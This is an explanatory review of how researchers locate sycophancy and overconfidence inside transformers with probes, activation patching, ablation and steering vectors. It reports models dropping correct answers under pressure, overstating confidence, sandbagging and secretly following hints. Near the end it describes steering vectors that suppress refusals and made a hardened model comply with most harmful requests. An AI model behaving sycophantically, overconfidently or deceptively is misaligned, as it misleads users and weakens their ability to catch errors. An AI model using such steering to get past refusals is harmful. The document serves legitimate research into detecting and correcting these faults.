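# Locating sycophancy and overconfidence inside transformers, and steering against them

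## Sycophancy, overconfidence and the parts of a transformer

Sycophancy and overconfidence are two well-documented faults of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A sycophantic model agrees with or gives in to a user when it would otherwise answer differently. An overconfident model states more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Both faults make errors harder to catch. A user who doubts a correct answer can talk the model out of it, and when asked how sure it is of a wrong answer, the model often gives a high number.

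Researchers have looked for the sources of sycophancy and overconfidence inside the network. They read its internal activations with probes (simple classifiers), swap activations between runs to test which ones cause the behaviour, and add steering vectors to strengthen or weaken it. To follow this work, readers need a few definitions and a rough picture of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

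### One exchange inside a transformer

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers that it lived closer to humans. The user offers no new facts but replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model apologises and switches to Stegosaurus.

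The network receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its own first answer sits in that sequence as text like the rest. At every token position the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. The vector starts out representing the token alone. Each layer then adds to it:

$$x_{l,t} = x_{l-1,t} + \sum_{h} a_{l,h,t} + m_{l,t}$$

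Here $x_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_{l,h,t}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer, and $m_{l,t}$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward block). Components can only add to the stream, but a component can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each available position, uses these weights to sum information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at a single position without using information from the others.

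In the dinosaur exchange, the second answer begins at the last position in the sequence. The user's objection and the correct first answer are at earlier positions, so they can influence the last position only through attention heads. MLP layers can then transform the information that the heads have moved there.

After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the next token is "You", as the start of "You are absolutely correct to question me!" That token joins the sequence, and the computation runs again to produce the one after it. By the time the model generates the part about dinosaurs, its apology is part of the input, and attention heads can copy from it. Even so, a model may apologise without changing its factual claims, as Genadi and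 colleagues note.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a graph whose modules pass information to one another through the residual stream. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models it studies, has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each, for a total of 576 heads and 36 MLP layers. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, for a total of 672 heads and 28 MLP layers. Locating a behaviour in even these small models means picking out a few of the 600 or 700 components and showing that they matter.

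### Forms of sycophancy

The dinosaur retraction is an example of changing a correct answer when challenged. This form of sycophancy is convenient to study because researchers can use a reference answer to check whether the change was an error.

A model can also agree with a false claim without having disputed it first. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for it. A model is sycophantic if it endorses the flat earth to soothe the user, but not if it recognises the humiliation and still states that the earth is round.

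Agreement with an opinion is harder to score because there may be no right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user gives a short biography that includes some views, presents an argument, and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that match the user's side, so 50% is neutral.

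The remaining form of sycophancy is praise, meaning flattery or credit beyond what is warranted. How to measure it is disputed. The ELEPHANT benchmark scores "social sycophancy", and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) lists three of its dimensions as validating the user's emotions, giving indirect responses instead of clear guidance, and adopting the user's framing uncritically. Pulipaka and colleagues object that such scores mix courtesy with giving in to the user. They had a model write 50 pairs of replies, with the same warm opening and reasoning within each pair. One reply reached the warranted conclusion, and the other endorsed the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 warranted replies and 48 of the 50 endorsements. Its framing scorer did better, flagging 10% of the warranted replies and 88% of the endorsements, but in a further test with varied delivery styles it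 also flagged most of the correct replies. A study that uses the validation score to look for the components behind sycophancy could therefore find the components behind politeness instead.

For answer changes, the usual measure is the sycophancy rate:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{answers that go from right to wrong after the challenge}}{\text{answers that were right at first}}$$

Genadi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and then challenged every answer. About 31% of answers stayed right, 21% went from right to wrong, 36% stayed wrong, and 11% went from wrong to right. The formula uses only the first two groups, which gives a rate of roughly 40% (21 out of 52). The rate for Llama-3.2-3B was 51.7%.

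These rates depend on the wording of the challenge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages over eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for immediate correction, because the more aggressive ones produce more agreement. The rates also depend on the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade the answers a third model gave to 400 mathematics and medical questions before and after a rebuttal with an invented citation. GPT-4o counted 47 changes from right to wrong, while Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 19 in the same answers.

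### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is what a model outputs, in words or numbers, when someone asks how sure it is. Zhao and colleagues collect it by having the model answer a factual question, then prompting it again to rate that answer from 0 to 99.

Token probability is different from stated confidence. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, whether or not anyone asks about confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of producing that exact wording. A stated "95" is text that the network predicts later, with the finished answer already in the sequence. The architecture doesn't force stated confidence to match token probability, so a model could give the first token of its answer a probability of 0.4 and then write 95.

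Researchers use both token probabilities and stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that commercial models often don't expose their token probabilities, while anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. They caution that this number may partly reflect instruction-following or the wording of the prompt.

High confidence is overconfidence only if it exceeds the model's accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% right, so its confidence was about correct, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident because it got 84% right.

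### Three scores for confidence

Let $p_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest summary is the mean of $p_i - y_i$, which is positive for an overconfident model. Most papers use one or more of three other scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

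$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

The result shifts somewhat with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs none:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an outcome. Lower is better for both ECE and Brier.

AUROC measures discrimination: whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

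$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows scores for ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, under three sets of confidences.

| Answers | Outcome | As stated | Each lowered by 0.3 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
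| 1–3 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4–5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6–7 | right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ECE | | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the "as stated" column, three of the five answers at 0.9 confidence are right, as are two of the five at 0.7, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in each bin. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12. Counting each tie as half gives (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

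Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence score brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged. Average confidence now matches accuracy, but the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. A model that always writes 0.5 also has an ECE of zero here, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. So an intervention that greatly lowers ECE may not make the model's confidence any more useful for that purpose.

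### Both faults in current models

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts earlier work by Laban and colleagues, in which simply asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. Current models still give way, at least under sustained pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight of them on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and keeps pushing for a favoured answer. Failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The failures include undue praise and skewed advice, so these are not sycophancy rates in the formula's sense. The researchers also made the test hard on purpose by keeping, where possible, a scenario from each pair of candidates that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

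A system prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but it also made the model colder. In a separate set of scenarios, replies that ignored or distorted what the user had shared rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Any intervention on a model's internals has to be compared with simple fixes like this one, and may well have similar side effects.

Overconfidence also persists, but it seems to vary with the model and the task, and some models are now underconfident. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, and found all of them overconfident. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 60 points for the others. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that when models had to name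 the author of a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, stating 15% and being right 17% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types.

The clearest recent case of confidence that is badly inflated but still informative comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, then let it try. Its average stated probability for the 87 valid conjectures was 0.617, but it solved only 9 of them, a rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and its ECE was 0.513. AUROC was still 0.714, meaning that it tended to give higher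 probabilities to the conjectures it went on to solve. These were forecasts of future success, which are harder to judge than an answer already given.

### Preference training as an explanation

The usual explanation for both faults is training on human preferences. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who cannot check the facts may favour the answer that agrees with them or sounds sure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and the preference models trained on their choices, often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) linked preference training to greater overconfidence in the confidence levels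 that models state.

Yang and colleagues now seriously challenge the explanation in the case of sycophancy. They tested three open model families (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) at every published stage of training. On three benchmarks covering factual answers, opinions and social advice, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On factual questions, the models gave up correct answers at rates between 59% and 78% even before any fine-tuning.

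Preference training probably still contributes to sycophancy, although most of the sycophancy in these small models first appears at a different stage. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training pairs scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the small models could have learned sycophancy from that data. Zhao and colleagues leave the same stage-by-stage comparison for overconfidence to future work.

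### The models that researchers can open up

To find components, researchers have to read and change activations in the middle of a computation. Outside researchers can do that only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models in these internal studies have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has about 72 billion. Genadi and colleagues use models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues use two with 3 billion and repeat part of the analysis on one with 7 billion. All of these models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the evidence that particular heads or layers drive a behaviour comes, so far, from small models.

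## Probing, patching and steering as ways to locate a behaviour

A claim that sycophancy is "located in" some layer or attention head can mean that the activations there carry readable information about whether the model will give in, that the component there causes it to give in, or that changing the activations there changes whether it gives in. Probing tests the first, patching and ablation test the second, and steering tests the third. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a probe can read the information from activations that don't cause the behaviour, and steering at one layer can change the behaviour even when a component elsewhere normally causes it.

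### Reading a property with a probe

To train a probe for sycophancy, researchers run a finished model on many conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer. They label each one $z=1$ if the model abandons its answer and $z=0$ if it keeps it. They save the activation $h$ at one site, such as the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token before the second answer. Then they fit a logistic regression:

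$$P(z=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe can fit a few hundred training conversations perfectly by chance. Only its accuracy on conversations held out of training counts as evidence. Repeating the procedure at every layer or head shows where the property is readable.

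Even held-out accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and points out that probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang proposed one comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave the inputs random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and subtracted that score from the real one:

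$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity. But the control was designed for properties of single words, and it is less clear how to apply it to a property of a whole conversation.

Wording is the more likely confound for sycophancy. If every conversation labelled 1 contains a blunt objection and every conversation labelled 0 a mild one, the probe may only be detecting bluntness. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the text, as well as with a random-label baseline. A probe has to beat that classifier before its accuracy counts as evidence about the model's internal processing.

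The model's own reply can also leak the label. Once the model has written "You are absolutely correct to question me!", a probe on later tokens can succeed just by detecting the apology. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and found that removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found a similar pattern for models that secretly follow a hint. Probes scored better when the model's written reasoning stayed in the input, but that reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and only 60–74% of the honest ones, so part of the gain may come from detecting the hint in the text. A probe meant to predict a retraction should therefore use activations from before the reply begins.

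A failed probe is also weak evidence. It shows that a linear classifier could not find the property at that site, but the model may still encode it in another form or somewhere else.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show whether later layers use the information it found. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value for a certain property, so the training data gave the model no reason to track it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from that model's activations.

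The way researchers fit a probe can itself steer it towards unused information. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for linear regression. They describe activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The probe's weight on one such direction is

$$w=\frac{c}{s^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the activation's position along that direction and the target, $s^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, dividing by a tiny variance produces a huge weight.

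In an invented example, one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, while another has variance 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that comes from sampling noise. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the noisy direction dominates the weight vector. A penalty with $\lambda/n = 0.1$ changes the weights to about 0.24 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues then tested real directions in Llama-2-7B, using probes for people's birth years. They took the activation for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its value along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a penalised probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction chosen purely for its causal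 effect. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted birth years more accurately, at least on the examples used to fit it. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target, which for two classes is the difference between their average activations. The causal effect rose as the penalty increased, then fell again.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap inside a single probe. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features, to remove features one group at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing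 features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed on held-out statements, to 12% for features that mattered to both and 8.5% for those that mattered only to the probe.

In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, and accuracy didn't rise. An intervention can therefore cause answers to change by making one word more likely, without affecting honesty. Sycophancy experiments with yes-or-no answers have the same problem.

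### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with the same component's activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains that this is a form of causal mediation analysis, which traces how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual procedure.

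For the dinosaur question, researchers would write two nearly identical conversations. The user objects to the correct answer in one and makes a neutral remark of the same length in the other, so that token positions line up. Both end with a request for a one-word answer. The run that shows the behaviour under study is called the "clean" run, even though the behaviour here is an error, and the comparison is called the "corrupted" run. The researchers save the activations from both, copy one head's output from one run into the other, and let the rest of the network continue as normal.

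They need a number for how far the model leans towards giving in. Let $m$ be the logit for "Stegosaurus" (wrong) minus the logit for "humans" (right). With invented values:

| Run | "Stegosaurus" | "humans" | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection (clean) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Neutral remark (corrupted) | 2.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| Neutral remark, with the head's output from the objection run | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
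| Objection, with the head's output from the neutral run | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Copying the head's output into the neutral run restores half of the difference between the two conversations:

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{-1-(-4)}{2-(-4)}=0.5$$

Copying in the other direction removes only (2 − 0.8)/6 = 0.2 of it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

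A study that patches in only one direction can miss real causes, because the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a retraction requires both head A and head B. Copying A alone into the neutral run does nothing, because B's signal is still missing, but taking A out of the objection run stops the retraction. If instead either head is enough, copying A alone produces a retraction, while taking A out does nothing because B remains.

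Denoising can also mislead about where a signal originates, because a late component's output in the objection run already reflects the effects of earlier components. If copying layer 25 restores the whole behaviour, a head in layer 14 may still have supplied the signal. Researchers separate these routes with path patching, which changes only the input that one component receives from another. This can show whether a head affects the answer directly or only through a particular MLP layer.

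Patching also finds only the components that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from a prompt about the Louvre points to components that handle the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian translation points to those that handle the language. Comparing an angry objection with a friendly remark could likewise pick out components that respond to anger. Using several versions of the corrupted prompt is the best protection against this.

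The choice of $m$ also matters. Components add to logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. They warn that a patch that only damages the network pushes all answers towards equal probability, which can look like partial restoration. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this. Stated confidence has no single right token to track, so Zhao and colleagues compare the average logits for a set of high numbers and a set of low ones.

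### Ablation and redundant components

Ablation removes a contribution and doesn't require a matched pair of prompts, although some versions use one. Let $a$ be a component's output, $h$ the residual stream and $\hat d$ a direction of length 1.

| Ablation | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a\to 0$ | Zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs |
| Mean | $a\to$ its average over many prompts | The result depends on the choice of prompts |
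| Resample | $a\to$ its value on another prompt | One replacement is noisy, so researchers need many |
| Projection | $h\to h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$ | It removes a direction without showing which component wrote it |

Zero ablation of even an unimportant component can break a network, because later layers then receive input unlike any in training. Unlike the other three kinds of ablation, projection ablation tests the effect of a direction, which several heads may write to.

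Redundancy is the harder problem. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the final logit of the top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls after ablation, when the outputs of later layers can change in response.

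In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

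If a layer contributed 2.0 to a logit, ablating it might lower that logit by only 0.6, because the rest of the model compensates for the loss. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the layer's role in the intact model, and with full compensation the layer would look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly optimistic about this problem, since compensation is usually incomplete and the remaining 30% of the effect is often still visible.

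For sycophancy, the problem may grow with model size. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that mean ablation of a set of attention heads had a clear effect in Mistral-7B but not in models with 70 billion parameters, though patching the same kind of head set still restored the behaviour in the large models. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, because if other heads can do the same work, the set would be sufficient but not necessary.

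Ablating components together helps show whether they back each other up or act in sequence. If two heads can replace each other, removing both has a much larger effect than the two separate effects added together. If they act in sequence, removing either one breaks the chain, so adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice. Zhao and colleagues saw the second pattern for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B. Ablating ten components together lowered their measure by 8.5, while the ten separate effects summed to about 20.3, roughly twice the measure's starting value.

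### Estimating many patches with gradients

Patching takes a separate run for every component or connection. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 connections, and Zhao and colleagues' graphs of two 3-billion-parameter models have over 500,000 each.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The gradient of $m$ with respect to an activation is how fast $m$ changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying that rate by the size of the planned change gives an estimate of the result:

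$$\Delta m\approx(a_{\text{corrupted}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

The estimate would be exact if $m$ were linear in the activation, but networks often saturate, so that beyond some point a larger activation makes no further difference. Suppose $m$ equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. The activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching would lower $m$ from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

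Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging gradients along a path between the runs. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the two prompts' input vectors $x$ in $K$ steps and takes the gradient at each blend:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u^{\text{corrupted}}-z_u^{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}\right|_{x_{\text{corrupted}}+\frac kK(x_{\text{clean}}-x_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

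Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$. In the toy case, five steps take gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives an estimate of −0.8, much closer to the true −1. More steps bring the estimate closer still.

On six simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching, consistently better than plain EAP. But on a task that requires picking the right name to finish a sentence, circuits from both gradient methods recovered only about 60% of the model's behaviour, measured by logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. Saturation also still affects EAP-IG. EAP-GP, a newer variant meant to reduce saturation, did no better in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent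 Way* (2026), and it did much worse on the name task.

Gradient scores are therefore a way to choose candidates for real interventions. Zhao and colleagues found that several early MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B had high scores, but ablating each layer individually changed nothing.

### Testing a proposed circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole. For faithfulness, they run the clean prompt but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run:

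$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit only}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the dinosaur model still reached $m=1.1$ with only its circuit intact, faithfulness would be (1.1 + 4)/6 = 0.85. A circuit can score high and still be incomplete. Some components work against a behaviour, and a circuit that leaves them out can score well with only half of the components that promote the behaviour.

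Completeness concerns what the circuit misses. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit complete if it omits no important component, including those that inhibit the behaviour, and they consider this hard to test. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of the signal that disappears when they ablate the circuit and keep everything else:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{without circuit}}}{m_{\text{clean}}}$$

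This version treats $m=0$ as the absence of the behaviour, so the percentage depends on where the chosen measure has its zero.

A circuit can pass both tests and still not be very specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Ablating a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than ablating the same number and type of random components. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The circuits shared many of the same MLP layers, which probably do general processing that every task needs.

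The result also depended on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces gradients with a different backward signal. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

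These findings seriously weaken any claim that a list of heads and MLP layers is "the sycophancy circuit". Ablating random components is too weak a control. A better test is to ablate circuits for unrelated tasks and see whether sycophancy falls just as much, and to ablate the sycophancy circuit and see what other abilities the model loses.

### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The most common way to build one is the difference of means. Researchers collect activations at one site from conversations where the model gives in and from matched ones where it doesn't, average each group, and subtract:

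$$v=\bar h_{\text{gives in}}-\bar h_{\text{holds firm}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is positive to make giving in more likely and negative to make it less likely. Researchers usually add the vector to the residual stream at one layer and every token position, but they can add it to the output of a single component instead. A probe's weights, scaled to length 1, can also serve as $v$, but Emneby and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe, at least one fitted by weakly penalised linear regression, may point in a direction that barely affects the output. Either way, researchers should choose $\alpha$ on different questions from the ones they report results on.

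A drop in sycophancy after steering needs several controls, because any large enough vector disturbs a network, and a disturbed model may agree less only because it answers less coherently. The basic control is to add random vectors of the same length as $\alpha v$ at the same site. If they reduce sycophancy about as much, the choice of direction didn't matter. Interventions on components need a similar control. Pandey compares the selected heads with random heads whose output weights have the same norm, so that a large effect can't be explained by the size of the vectors the heads write. Tiwari and colleagues check that the output is still a valid "True" or "False" before they interpret any change.

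The practical control for a steering vector is a plain instruction, such as Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy-first system prompt. If the instruction works as well and has the same side effects, the vector has little practical advantage, though it may still be scientifically interesting.

### Steering at a site the model doesn't use

Even if a vector passes every control and reliably stops retractions when added at layer 12, that layer may play no part in ordinary retractions. All later layers receive the residual stream, so if layer 20 turns a certain direction into agreement, subtracting that direction at any earlier layer may prevent the agreement, though the signal might normally come from a head in layer 17. The experiment would then have found a convenient place to intervene without locating the source of the signal. Conversely, stated confidence is sometimes readable at a site where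 steering does nothing.

Another reason for doubt is that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations at a given layer form a finite set of points in a continuous space. A prompt could reproduce a steered activation only if adding the vector to one of these points landed exactly on another, which has probability zero. The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector built to force a match at one token position almost surely loses the match at the next. The result assumes smooth activation functions, standard random initialisation and exact arithmetic.

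On its own, the theorem proves less than it seems to. It would apply even to a steering vector too small to change a single word of the output, and it doesn't establish how close steered activations are to natural ones. It also concerns only internal states, so a prompt could still produce the same reply as steering.

The experiments are more informative, though small. Mishra and colleagues steered three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They searched the vocabulary, token by token, for a prompt that would reproduce the activations. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The natural activations closest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, which produced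 the ordinary reply without steering.

They also tried to reach the steered state of Llama-3.2-1B by prompting it with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. At 32 and 64 examples the model often complied, as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the two interventions produced similar behaviour through different internal states.

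Steering can bring about behaviour that a standard prompting trick can't. One model tested was a version of Llama-3-8B that developers had trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations. Forcing its reply to begin with "Here" never made it comply with a harmful request, but steering made it comply with 91% of them.

If a steering vector suppresses sycophancy, later layers respond to that vector, but they may not respond to the same signal in ordinary conversations. Testing whether they do requires patching in activations from real runs. Patching is also somewhat artificial because it combines parts of two runs in a way that perhaps no prompt would, but each value it inserts is one that the component produced on some input.

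## Attention heads and MLP layers in sycophantic answer changes

Most researchers who have looked for the source of sycophantic answer changes attribute them to attention heads, usually a small set in the middle layers. A few have instead reported effects from neurons inside MLP layers. Genadi and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Tyrannosaurus example, compared these sites most directly. They trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP layers and the individual heads of two small models, then steered at each kind of site.

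### Probing and steering at three kinds of site

Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered TruthfulQA questions in their own words. The user then objected without offering an alternative, and GPT-4o graded the answers from before and after the objection. The researchers fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each layer's residual stream, each MLP layer's output and each attention head.

In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe separated retractions from firm replies with 99.6% accuracy, at layer 15. The best MLP probe reached 97.3%, at around layer 10. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy, and the contrast between heads was even sharper in Llama. Genadi and colleagues call the signal "most linearly accessible" in the heads in their published abstract, but no head could be much more accurate than the 99.6% residual-stream probe, so the argument for favoring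 the heads depends on the steering results.

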